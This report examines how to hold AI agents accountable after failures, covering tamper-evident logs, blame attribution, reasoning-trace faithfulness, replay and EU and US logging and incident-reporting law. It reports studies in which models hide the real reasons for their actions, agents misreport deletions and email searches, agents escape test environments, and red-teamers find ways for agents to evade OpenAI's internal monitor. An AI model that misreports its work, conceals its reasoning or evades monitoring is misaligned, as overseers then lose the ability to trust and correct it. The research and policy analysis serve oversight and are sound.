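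An entry can also be false from the moment the software writes it. Schneier and Kelsey point out that once an intruder controls the machine, the intruder can make it write anything, and no cryptography can make those entries true. Published roots limit the damage to entries written after the last root published before the break-in, but investigators can identify those entries only if they know when the break-in happened. Software errors can also produce false entries without an intruder. Hash chains would not have corrected the faulty accounting records on which British courts convicted sub-postmasters in the Post Office Horizon case.

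Publishing a root also does not oblige anyone to hand over the evidence. The root contains no account of what happened, so the customer still needs the entry, the hashes that connect it to the root and, if the company encrypted the entry, a key. If the company refuses to supply them or has lost them, whether that counts against it is a legal question. A company might also delay publishing a root until it has chosen which version of events to record. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest having an outside watcher check that roots appear on schedule.

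### Disclosing one event and not the others

Privacy gives a company a respectable reason to refuse disclosure. The batch that contains the leaked email may also hold 99 events about other people. This is why the Flight Recorder gives each event its own key. It derives the keys in two steps:

batch key K(t) = F(master secret, batch number)

event key k(t, i) = F(K(t), event number)

F is a one-way function, so someone who has an event key cannot use it to derive the batch key or the key to another event. If the auditor needs the four events that led to the email, the company releases four keys. The auditor decrypts those events, hashes the contents and checks the hashes against the records under the published root. The company can't substitute a more favorable text, because the hash of that text would not match.

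The company could still try to release only the events that help its case. This would be hard to hide from an auditor who has the full list of records for the batch, because each record's tool name, time and sequence number stay unencrypted. The auditor could see that event 57 was an outgoing email and ask for its key.

Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that this protection relies on a cooperative audit. If a court orders the company to surrender the batch key, whoever receives it can read all 100 events. Deleting one event's key does not erase the data, because anyone with the batch key can derive the event key again. The company has to destroy or replace the batch key, and Bindschaedler and colleagues do not claim that even this satisfies European data protection law.

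Schneier and Kelsey's original design used a similar idea. Its trusted machine gives readers keys only to the types of entry they may see, and those keys do not let them change anything.

### From a verified record to a finding of responsibility

*Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) describes a system meant to divide responsibility among several agents that contributed to a harm, which a sound record alone does not do. Each agent signs its messages, lists the earlier messages it acted on and states the effect it intends. The system seals the messages in Merkle trees. After an incident, an operator defines the harm, such as "private data left the company", and the system traces back from it through the listed messages. It sets aside commands that never took effect, then reruns the incident with particular messages changed to see whether the harm would still have occurred.

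Each cause receives a grade,

ρ = 1 / ( |X| + |W| )

where |X| is the smallest number of messages that must change together to avert the harm, and |W| is the number of other messages that the analysis has to hold fixed to show this. If changing one message would have stopped the leak, its author's grade is 1. Now suppose that two agents each attached the same confidential file. Removing one attachment would not have helped, so X contains both messages and each agent gets 1/2. The grades measure involvement and need not add up to 1.

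Audita finds an agent culpable only if its grade is above zero and its own signed messages broke a duty that someone had registered for it. Du and Chen prove several guarantees about these findings:

- An agent that kept to its duties is never found culpable, even if other agents conspire against it.
- Conspirators can make an innocent agent a genuine cause of harm, for example by leaking data only when that agent files its routine report. Audita can then produce a certificate that identifies them.
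- Deleting evidence widens the range of possible grades and leaves a flagged gap with an author's name on it, so a guilty agent cannot obtain a clean acquittal that way.

The proofs rest on three assumptions. The first is that the company can rerun its system exactly, with the same model and settings. A company that rents a model over the internet usually can't, and would get statistical estimates instead. The second is that agents influence one another only through the recorded channel. When Du and Chen moved 31% of the coordination outside that channel, Audita could not detect 0.157 of the responsibility, but it did not shift that blame onto anyone else. The third is that nobody steals a signing key. Du and Chen's implementation signs with Ed25519, so if Valsorda is right about the NSA's advisory, an attacker might be able to forge signatures without stealing a key.

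In simulated incidents, forged entries did not change Audita's findings when the record was signed, but they framed an innocent agent in all 450 attempts on an unsigned copy of the same record. Attackers with valid keys made a compliant agent a cause of the harm in all 600 trials but never got it convicted. On failures from real language models solving maths problems, Audita's responsibility error, the distance between its grades and the correct ones, was 0.159, compared with 0.589 for a language model acting as judge.

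The last comparison favours Audita, because Du and Chen defined the correct grades with the same theory of cause and duty that Audita applies. A reduced version, tested on 184 existing transcripts that it could not rerun, identified the responsible agent 41% of the time, compared with 41% to 51% for the language-model judges. Du and Chen have not yet tested the system on physical robots or in a company's live operations.

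The findings also depend heavily on who writes the duties. Changing the duties while holding the causal facts constant reversed the finding of culpability in 69.8% of cases. If a company registered few duties for its own agents, they would seldom be found culpable. An agent can also follow every duty and still cause harm through an honest mistake. Du and Chen prove that when such mistakes are possible, no standard based only on an agent's recorded conduct can both clear every compliant agent and catch every harmful error.

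### When the log is missing

Sometimes only the agents' text survives, for instance because someone pasted it into a report and the company later deleted its logs. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a hidden signal that can still identify which agent wrote each part. Each agent has a secret key, which the software uses to shift the odds of each next word very slightly as the agent writes. An investigator with a register of the keys scores every stretch of the text against each key and looks for points where the best match changes.

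The method identified authors with 82% to 87% accuracy, a modest gain over the 74% to 84% achieved by two existing watermarking schemes that the researchers adapted to the task. Language models that guessed from the text alone were less than 33% accurate.

Knowing who wrote a passage does not reveal whose mistake caused the failure. The analysis tools in the experiment identified the responsible agent in only 33% to 54% of cases, even when the transcript named every agent. With the names removed, the tools kept 45% to 65% of that accuracy by using the hidden signal.

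The company must have installed the signal before the incident and kept the register of keys. The method also relies on honest agents, because heavy rewriting degrades the signal and the researchers did not test it against anyone trying to remove or forge it. It could therefore help a company that lost its logs by accident, but a company that wanted to hide an agent's part in a leak could leave the signal off.

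## Can a log show why an agent acted?

Even a complete, unaltered log may not show why the agent put private details in the email, which is the customer's most obvious question. The answer affects what the company should fix. If the employee's request was ambiguous, the company can train its staff. If a document the agent read contained a hidden instruction, the company needs to screen documents. If the model tends to copy in whatever it has just read, neither remedy will help much.

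People use "the reason" for at least four different things.

| Kind of reason | In the email case | Where an investigator would find it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inputs and instructions | The employee's request, the company's standing instructions, the records the agent opened | In the log, if the company kept the content |
| Reasoning trace | Text the model wrote before acting, such as "the customer will want the account history" | In the log, if the provider releases the trace and the company keeps it |
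| Later explanation | The agent's reply when an employee asks why it included the details | In the agent's answers after the event |
| Internal computation | The calculations that produced the words of the email | Inside the model |

Inputs show only what could have influenced the agent. If it read twelve records before writing the email, the log can't show which of them affected what it wrote. A reasoning trace, the text a model writes while working towards an answer or action, seems like the natural way to find out.

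### Whether to keep the reasoning trace

Specialists disagree about whether an agent's reasoning belongs in the log. International guidance from July 2026 advises developers to record reasoning traces, including how the agent divided up its goal, which plans it rejected and how retrieved information affected its decisions. Readers can't tell from a list of actions whether an agent misread a restriction or noted it and went ahead anyway. Rejected plans may leave no other evidence, because the agent never carried them out. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's investigations of unwanted behaviour often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

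Bindschaedler and colleagues left the trace out of the Agent Flight Recorder. They argue that traces are not stable enough to record because they vary between providers and model versions. Traces also raise privacy and intellectual property concerns, and a provider's contract may forbid logging them. The recorder keeps the model's proposed action and the effects that followed, which investigators can compare with other systems' records.

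The privacy objection seems the easiest to answer, since the recorder already encrypts sensitive content and can release it one event at a time. Encryption doesn't remove a contractual ban, or help when a provider never hands over the trace. But the case for keeping traces depends mostly on whether they are good evidence of what influenced the agent.

### What traces leave out

In 2025, Anthropic researchers tested this by planting hints in questions. If a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its trace mentioned the hint. According to *Mind the GAP* (2026), the trace mentioned it in fewer than 20% of cases. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a follow-up with the same six types of hint, all pointing to a wrong answer. For example, one hint attributes the answer to a Stanford professor, and another to unauthorised access to the answer key.

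An agent gets much of its information from tools, not from the user's message. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested whether this affects how faithful a model's chain of thought is. They gave 15 open-weight models contested questions, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees, along with a cue to the user's preference. The same cue appeared either in the user's message or in a tool result, and it was either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails or browsing history, from which the model had to infer the preference. The researchers counted only cases in which the model had taken no firm side without the cue.

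They then calculated how often an answer followed the preference although the trace recorded no decision to do so:

u = f × (1 − v)

where f is the share of answers that followed the preference, and v is the share of those whose trace recorded the decision. If 50 answers in 100 follow the preference and 30 of those 50 have a trace that records the decision, then f is 0.5, v is 0.6 and u is 0.2.

Between 43% and 58% of answers followed the preference, depending on the form and location of the cue. On all 15 models, u was 3 to 21 percentage points higher when the cue came from a tool than when it was in the user's message. Telling the models to attribute information to its source narrowed this gap on seven models and widened it on four. The narrower gap was hardly an improvement on four of the seven, because it came mainly from a rise in u for cues in the user's message.

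Gema and colleagues also asked another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, to read the transcripts and score how far each answer had been tailored to the user. When it scored one answer that followed the cue and one that didn't, it gave the answer that followed the cue a higher score 71% to 73% of the time. Access to the trace added only one or two points when the cue was in the user's message, and made no detectable difference when the cue came from a tool. For a weaker monitor, access to the trace added two to three points in both settings.

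The comparison between messages and tools is more reliable than the absolute rates. A language model judged the traces, and a second judge found recorded decisions more often for every model. The test is also strict, because a trace fails if it mentions the preference but no decision to follow it. Still, the email agent learns about customers through tools, where the traces in this experiment were least informative.

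### Whether the trace affects the action

A trace can omit important influences and still help determine what the agent does. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) describes an experiment with pairs of histories that differed in whether a file was locked. When each history kept its own reasoning, the agent moved the locked file in 4 pairs and the unlocked file in 37. When the researchers swapped the reasoning between the two histories in each pair, the agent moved the locked file in 39 pairs and the unlocked file in 4. When they kept the reasoning fixed and changed the history, the action changed in at most two pairs.

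*Project Ariadne* (2026) reports a contrary case. Researchers forced an agent to start from the premise that people do not cause climate change, but its final answer barely changed, with a similarity score of 0.97. They concluded that the trace was a justification written after the fact. One case can't establish much, and this one can be read more favourably, because a model that discards a false premise and returns to the right answer may be working well.

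The two results are compatible if traces matter most when a model has to work something out in writing. An agent may need to write down which files are locked, but it can answer a familiar question about the climate without writing out any steps. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites earlier research in which traces tended to be faithful when the model needed them for the task. It also cites evidence that models sometimes keep writing out reasoning long after they have settled on an answer.

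Newer models may need to write out their reasoning less often. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without doing so, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning traces less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) argues that anyone who relies on traces as evidence should test whether those traces represent the model's decision process and publish the result. For the email case, this suggests using the trace as a source of leads. If the trace mentions an instruction in a customer's record, investigators know where to look, but such an instruction may have caused the leak even if the trace doesn't mention it.

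### Asking the agent afterwards

An explanation given after the event is weaker evidence. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, asked three open-weight models for 50 kinds of list, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. They inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning trace telling it to omit an item it almost always included, such as Einstein from the list of scientists. The sentence gave either an extreme reason (hatred of humans) or a plausible one (pseudoscientific groups had misused his name). They then asked the model why it had left the item out.

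| Model | Item in list, nothing inserted | Item in list, extreme reason | Item in list, plausible reason | Reply disclosed extreme reason | Reply disclosed plausible reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

The sentence inserted into the model's private reasoning usually changed the list, but in most replies the model gave another reason, such as wanting to cover a range of fields. Hao and colleagues describe this as concealment. Concealment would require the model to have access to the inserted sentence when it answered, but many chat systems remove earlier reasoning before the next turn. At least one reply referred to the private reasoning, so the sentence was available some of the time.

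The disclosure rates also need adjusting, because the researchers asked the question after all 30,000 insertions, including those that had failed to remove the item. Among the lists that did change, DeepSeek-R1's disclosure rate could be as high as 7% for extreme reasons (5.1 divided by 73.6) and 63% for plausible ones (35.3 divided by 56.4). The finding about extreme reasons therefore holds up well, while the one about plausible reasons depends on the model. In both cases, an investigator who has only the agent's explanation can't tell whether it is accurate.

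Agents can also misreport what they did. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes how 20 researchers spent two weeks trying to make agents fail in a live test environment. One agent reported that it had deleted a confidential email, but it had only reset its own mail program, and its owner could still see the message in the mailbox. When a researcher asked another agent for every email from a 12-hour period, it listed six, then 18 after he told it to check. Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures exist, not to measure how common they are.

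A log should therefore record "email deleted" as the agent's report, and evidence of the deletion should come from the mail server. The Flight Recorder follows the same principle, since its entry for effects contains the observable outcome, not the agent's interpretation of it.

### Running the agent again

Replay, the step in which Audita reruns an incident with something changed, also lets investigators test a suspected reason without relying on the agent's account. An exact replay needs much more than an ordinary log. Going by the conditions that Du and Chen set, the company would have to keep:

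- the model's exact weights, the numbers that training produced, because a provider may update the model behind a product name
- the settings, including the random seed, a starting number that fixes the chance element in the choice of each word
- the full text that the model read and the versions of its tools
- the state of its surroundings, such as the customer database and the outside service's responses

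The replay must also run alone on the server. Computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and a server may change the order when it handles several requests together. That small difference can change which word the model picks when two are almost equally likely, and the rest of the run may then diverge.

A log in Sharif's format could not support a replay on its own, because it holds only hashes of the inputs.

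With a rented model, the result is a statistical estimate. Suppose investigators suspect that a sentence in one customer's record caused the agent to leak data. They rerun the agent, and it leaks the data in 90 of 100 runs with the sentence and 12 of 100 runs without it. Removing the sentence has cut the risk by 78 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 69 to 87. Du and Chen would also report how closely the agent's actions in the reruns matched those in the original log, because a rerun that differs from the log is poor evidence about the incident.

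This would be strong evidence that the sentence made a difference, but the 12 other leaks show that the agent can disclose the data without it. Removing the agent's permission to send email would have prevented all of them, and an approval step might have too. Audita can treat a required intervention that never happened as a cause, so investigators could also rerun the agent with the missing approval added. Replay can identify several changes that would have prevented the harm. Which of them counts as "the reason" depends partly on what each party should have done.

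### Reading the model's internal activity

None of these methods measures the model's computation directly. Between reading words and producing them, a model computes long lists of numbers called activations, which Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares to neural activity. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a way to turn activations into text. One model writes a description of an activation, and another tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. The two are trained together, which rewards descriptions that contain enough information for the reconstruction. This provides a check on the text, but a description could support a good reconstruction and still contain a false statement.

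Lindsey's December 2026 update reports that translating internal activity into text is proving tractable, and that Anthropic already bases some of its working monitors on such tools. The team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The same caution seems right when using them as evidence. Investigators can use them to find a possible reason that is missing from the trace, then test it by replay.

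Anyone with the exact weights and the full text can recompute a model's activations by running the text through it again, so a company would not have to log them as they occur. A deployer that rents the model doesn't have the weights, so it would need the provider's help.

### What an affected person can demand

A person subject to an automated decision needs an explanation they can understand and dispute. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, grants one for decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. Article 15 entitles the person to meaningful information about the logic involved, and Article 22 gives them safeguards such as the right to contest the decision. These rules would probably cover an agent's refusal to give someone credit, but probably not the leaked email, because sending it was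 not a decision about the customer.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, a mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated credit assessment found that she could not afford it. The assessment company told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, and argued that it could withhold further details as trade secrets. The information it provided also suggested that her credit standing was very good, which contradicted the result.

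The court held that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. It said that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. By that reasoning, a company could not satisfy the GDPR by handing over an agent's log. A fluent explanation written by the agent would also fall short if it did not describe what had actually happened, and the experiments by Hao and colleagues show how easily that can occur. The company would still need the log to check its explanation.

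A person affected by a decision cannot easily check the explanation they are given. The Viennese court that referred the case worried that the right would be useless if companies could give false information undetected. An expert it appointed proposed that the woman also receive a list of the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could test the explanation for consistency. The nearest equivalent for an agent would be a set of replays.

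Article 86 of the EU's AI Act can apply even when a person made the final decision, so it covers some decisions that the GDPR's rules miss. According to the consolidated text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, it applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of most kinds of high-risk system listed in the Act's Annex III. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, unless other EU law already gives them that right.

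Article 86 of the EU AI Act was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. Amendments in July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, and it is unclear how much people can use Article 86 before those duties begin. The article requires the deployer to provide the explanation. If the deployer has neither the reasoning trace nor the model's weights, it will have to build its explanation from the inputs, the output and what its own staff did with them.

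## Which records does the law require, and can regulators rely on them?

A company can explain what an agent did only from the records it has kept, and the law requires it to keep some of them. In the email case, the EU's GDPR obliges the company to document the leak, its effects and the remedy, and to notify the data protection authority within 72 hours unless the leak is unlikely to put anyone at risk. But the company can write that document afterwards, from whatever evidence it has. The EU's AI Act requires a log from the start, but only for systems it classes as high-risk, which probably don't include an agent that only answers customers' emails.

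### Which agents count as high-risk

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two ways a system can be high-risk. The first applies if the system is a product covered by the laws in the Act's Annex I, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the product needs a third-party check before sale. The second depends on how the system is used. Annex III lists sensitive areas such as hiring, education, credit and law enforcement, so an agent that ranks job applicants is normally high-risk.

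General-purpose agents are harder to classify because their sellers advertise them for almost anything. Under the draft guidelines, a system is high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding CV sorting in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising shows the agent doing it. If the provider does exclude such uses properly and a company uses the agent to sort CVs anyway, that company can become subject to the provider's duties. On this reading, many office agents now on sale would be high-risk unless their sellers changed their marketing.

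Splitting work among several agents does not avoid the EU AI Act's high-risk rules. Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the draft guidelines treat agents that feed data to a decision-making system as part of one system. Enzai quotes a passage that applies the same principle to "complex, interconnected setups like agentic AI systems" with a joint high-risk purpose. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, adding a human reviewer does not avoid the rules either, because a reviewer does not change the system's purpose.

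These guidelines are a draft, and even the final version will not bind the courts. The provider also makes the first assessment, and can conclude that a system in an Annex III area is not high-risk because it poses no significant risk, provided it documents its reasoning and registers the system. A regulator can ask for that assessment only after it becomes aware of the system.

### The chain from log to report

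Suppose the company now uses its agent to sort job applications and send the rejections. The duties for high-risk systems then apply, and five articles determine what a regulator could later find out.

| Article | Who has the duty | What the company must do | Main limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime | No list of required fields for most systems |
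| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs for at least six months | Only logs under its control |
| 26 | Deployer | Monitor the system and keep the logs for at least six months | Only logs under its control |
| 21 | Provider | Give authorities access to the logs on a reasoned request | Only authorities can ask |
| 73 | Provider, in some cases the deployer | Report serious incidents within 15 days, or sooner for the gravest | The deadline runs from when the company becomes aware |

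*Article 12* of the EU AI Act requires logging of events relevant to spotting risks or substantial modifications, monitoring the product after sale, and letting the deployer monitor how it operates. The article specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. The hiring agent has no comparable list, so its provider could decide that a field for human approval was irrelevant. A regulator would then have to argue that the deployer couldn't monitor the agent without one.

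Article 12 does not require the log to be tamper-evident either. A guide for companies from Spain's AI supervisor (AESIA, 2025) lists integrity and authenticity among the principles of good record-keeping, but it isn't binding.

Article 19, as copied on artificialintelligenceact.eu, and the European Commission's *Article 26* require providers and deployers, respectively, to keep the logs they control. For a hiring agent that runs on a rented model, the provider may hold records of the model's outputs while the deployer holds records of the emails sent. An outside service that supplied data about an applicant may be neither, in which case these articles do not require it to keep any records.

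Six months is also short. A rejected applicant who learns in the eighth month that the agent had confused her with someone else could find that the company has already deleted the log. Both articles require the period to suit the system's purpose, which might justify keeping a hiring log for longer, but the company must decide how long.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 21* gives access to a "competent authority", which must give reasons for its request and keep what it receives confidential. Deployers have a more general duty to cooperate with authorities. The applicant cannot use either provision to see the log. She has the rights to an explanation under Article 86 and the GDPR, and a civil court may be able to order disclosure of evidence.

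The European Commission's *Article 73* says that the company must report serious incidents to the authorities. Serious incidents include malfunctions that "directly or indirectly" lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights. If the hiring agent systematically rejected older applicants, that could count as such a breach. The company has 15 days to report, or ten for a death and two for a widespread infringement or disruption of critical infrastructure. It can send an incomplete report first and finish it later.

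The article also requires the provider to tell the authorities before it alters the system during an investigation in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. This helps to preserve the evidence a replay would need. But the rule covers only the provider's investigations and does not expressly mention routine updates, which could destroy the same evidence.

The deadline for reporting an incident starts when the provider or deployer becomes aware of it. This weakens the reporting duty, because a company that logs little is less likely to become aware of incidents. Article 26 partly corrects for this by requiring deployers to monitor the system, and a regulator could treat a deployer's ignorance of an incident as a failure to monitor. But the regulator would have to prove that failure without the records that good monitoring would have produced.

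### When the duties begin

The duties in Articles 12, 19, 21 and 26 were due to start in August 2026 for the uses in Annex III. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, delayed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. It cites late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities as reasons.

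Article 73 is in a different chapter, and the amendment did not change that chapter's starting date. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) notes that general application of the Act still began in August 2026. The reporting duty covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them are among those postponed, so in practice the duty does not seem to apply to any system yet. Another provision exempts high-risk systems already on the market before the new dates, unless their design changes significantly afterwards.

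The exemption could matter more than the delay. A hiring agent launched in November 2027 could be sold for years without the logging duties if its design stayed the same, because the amendment extends the exemption to every later unit of the same type and model. But few agents stay the same for long. Replacing the underlying model would probably count as a significant change, while revising the agent's instructions might not, and the Act doesn't make clear which changes count. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

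The law has no separate logging rule for agents. The amendment mentions "Agentic AI" only in a list of codes that describes which technologies a conformity assessment body is competent to examine.

### The missing standards

Article 12 leaves the contents of most logs open, so technical standards have to specify them. A company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement once the EU has cited that standard in its Official Journal. *EU AI Act* (2025), by the German electrotechnical association VDE, describes prEN 18229-1 as the European draft intended to gain this status. The draft covers logging alongside other requirements and refers to the international draft ISO/IEC 24970 for more detail on logs.

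Voting on the international draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), ran from 18 November 2025 to 10 February 2026. The catalogue entry listed a forecast publication date of 14 June 2027. If the forecast holds, providers of Annex III systems will have less than six months after publication before their duties start.

The draft names three kinds of trigger for a log entry: ordinary operation, automated monitoring and human oversight. It largely lets the company choose which events to log, based on its own assessment of risk. The company must document and justify its criteria, so a regulator can at least challenge them. Some of the wording is weaker than an investigator would like. For example, entries "should be timestamped", which in a standard is a recommendation; a requirement would use "shall". The company must identify what protection its logs need for integrity and confidentiality,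 but the draft doesn't prescribe hash chains or outside witnesses.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that better logs of this kind would still miss many failures. System logs record inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors, but harmful decisions often come from confusion between people and the system about who was supposed to check what. The paper proposes recording when authority passes between person and AI, the system's intended and actual roles, where oversight took place, how people corrected misunderstandings, and who was responsible for the final decision.

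In the hiring case, an ordinary log might show that the agent recommended rejection and a recruiter clicked "confirm" four seconds later. The proposed format would also show whether the recruiter was supposed to make the decision or only check for obvious errors. This is useful, and the legal argument has some basis because Article 12 explicitly ties logging to the deployer's monitoring. The paper illustrates its format with an invented hiring process and a real dispute about an airline's chatbot. These examples show that the format can describe such failures, but not that companies would fill it in accurately. "Who owned the decision" is often the point in dispute, and a company that controls the form could name the recruiter every time.

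The ISO draft partly serves the same goal. It defines a "transfer of control" as a change in who controls the system, and it treats human interventions as a reason to log. But the log may not show whether the person in control was paying attention.

### What vehicle recorders do better

UN Regulation No. 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver steering. For several years, it has required cars with these systems to have a "data storage system for automated driving". This records a fixed list of events, including when the driving system switches on or off, asks the driver to take over, starts an emergency manoeuvre or detects a collision. Each entry has a date and time and, where relevant, a reason. The data must survive a serious crash, and the manufacturer must protect it against manipulation. A separate event data recorder captures details such as speed and braking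 in the seconds around a crash.

The storage system's records show only whether the person or the automated system was driving, not why the car failed to brake. Its list of events can be short because a car has few modes and the regulation defines the transitions between them. An office agent has no single switch that marks when it took over. It may carry out a plan that a manager approved in outline, under permissions that an administrator set months ago, while an employee looks at some of the results.

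German law makes even a narrow record useful for accident claims. Section 63a of the Road Traffic Act requires vehicles with highly automated driving to store the time and position of each change of control. The data must normally be deleted after six months, or after three years if the vehicle was in an accident. The vehicle's keeper must also arrange for other people to receive the data when they need it for a legal claim about that accident. The EU AI Act's logging articles set a six-month minimum retention period whether or not anything has gone wrong, and they give an injured person no right to the log.

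### Reporting laws in the United States, and Singapore's framework

American state laws on advanced AI concentrate on rare disasters. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most capable models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. Such incidents include losing control of a model in a way that causes death or injury. The report must give the incident's date, the reason it qualifies and a short plain description. The state doesn't have to release the report to the public.

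New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have 72 hours to report an incident, and a first violation can cost up to $1 million. A company that learned of an incident on 1 March 2027 would therefore have to report it to New York by 4 March and to California by 16 March, unless the danger was imminent.

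Both laws help with accountability because they require a company to give a regulator an account of a serious failure, and a false account can later count against the company. Neither law would require anyone to report the leaked email or the confused job application, and neither specifies what an agent's log must contain.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework advises companies to limit an agent's tools and permissions, make named people responsible for it, decide when a human must approve an action, and monitor it once it is running. This advice comes closer to addressing the failures of handover and oversight than Article 12 does, but it is voluntary.

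### Can a regulator trust records that a company keeps about itself?

All these laws leave the company to record its own conduct. It chooses most of the events to log, stores the logs and decides whether an incident has to be reported. Like any interested party that holds a log, it could omit or alter entries that count against it, though carelessness may be the more common problem. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* reports that most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often can't prove that the policies cover a particular AI system, or that anyone knows how to retrieve its logs.

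A regulator can reduce its dependence on the company in several ways. The EU's amending law lets the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces many of the Act's rules, enter a company's premises, copy its records, question its staff, appoint outside auditors and order it to preserve data. A company that gives misleading answers can be fined. If it resists an inspection, the Office can add daily penalties of up to 5% of the company's average daily turnover.

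The Office has these powers mainly over agents whose maker also developed the underlying model, and over AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. A national authority would usually supervise a company that builds its agent on another company's model.

Some logs may be gone before the Office orders a company to preserve them. The Office can impose penalties up to five years after an infringement ends, but a company may lawfully delete many logs after six months. When a national authority refers a case, the Office has up to four months just to decide whether to act.

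The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) instead enforces general consumer law and asks for the evidence afterwards. Its chair, Andrew Ferguson, told an event in September 2026 that "audit trails tell the real story". Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, argues that this creates a de facto federal standard, under which companies will need unchangeable logs of who authorised a task, with what permissions and within what limits. One remark is weak support for that conclusion, since the FTC has issued no such rule and a company could still satisfy the FTC with other evidence. But the remark is a fair guide to what its investigators will ask for first.

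Regulators may already be asking for such records. Zweifel-Keegan cites reports from the end of September that the FTC has opened a formal investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, after agents operated outside their test environments. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December 2026 that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month over agents that escaped from tests.

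The European inquiry could expose a gap in the AI Act's logging duties. According to *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (The Next Web, 2026), some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, the logging duties would not apply to some of an agent's riskiest runs, which take place before it goes on sale. However, the Commission has separate powers over general-purpose models, including the power to evaluate them.

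### Independent audits and embedded assessors

Someone else could instead check the records before anything goes wrong. In July 2026, Illinois passed the first state law to require annual independent audits of large AI developers (Morrison Foerster, 2026, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). The audits begin in 2028.

Two companies have given outside evaluators access sooner. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff have employee-like access, and compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) names four organisations, including METR, that each work within an agreed scope. They publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

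An earlier exercise suggests that this kind of access can reveal gaps in monitoring. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) describes how two researchers spent three weeks testing the system that watches OpenAI's internal agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid it. They also found that, when the testing began, the system did not cover reinforcement learning runs, a stage of training in which models practise tasks. An auditor who read only the system's alerts would have had no reason to suspect this.

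Bank examiners work for a regulator that can restrict or close a bank. The assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI can publish what they find, within limits, but can't order either company to change anything. The FTC's inquiry into METR also raises the question of who oversees the assessors, whatever the inquiry concludes.

Michael Power, an accounting scholar, made a more general criticism in *The Audit Society* (1997). Auditors can rarely examine everything an organisation does, so they examine its system of internal controls instead. Organisations respond by producing the documents that auditors look for. Outsiders are then reassured by the audit without learning much about the work itself, and when something goes wrong, people tend to call for more auditing. With agents, an auditor could confirm that the approval field is filled in for all 10,000 emails without anyone asking how a single employee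 approved that many in a week.

Audits can work, but whether they do depends on their design. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in Gujarat, India, where factories had been choosing and paying the auditors who measured their pollution. Those auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. The auditors became far more truthful, and the factories reduced their pollution.

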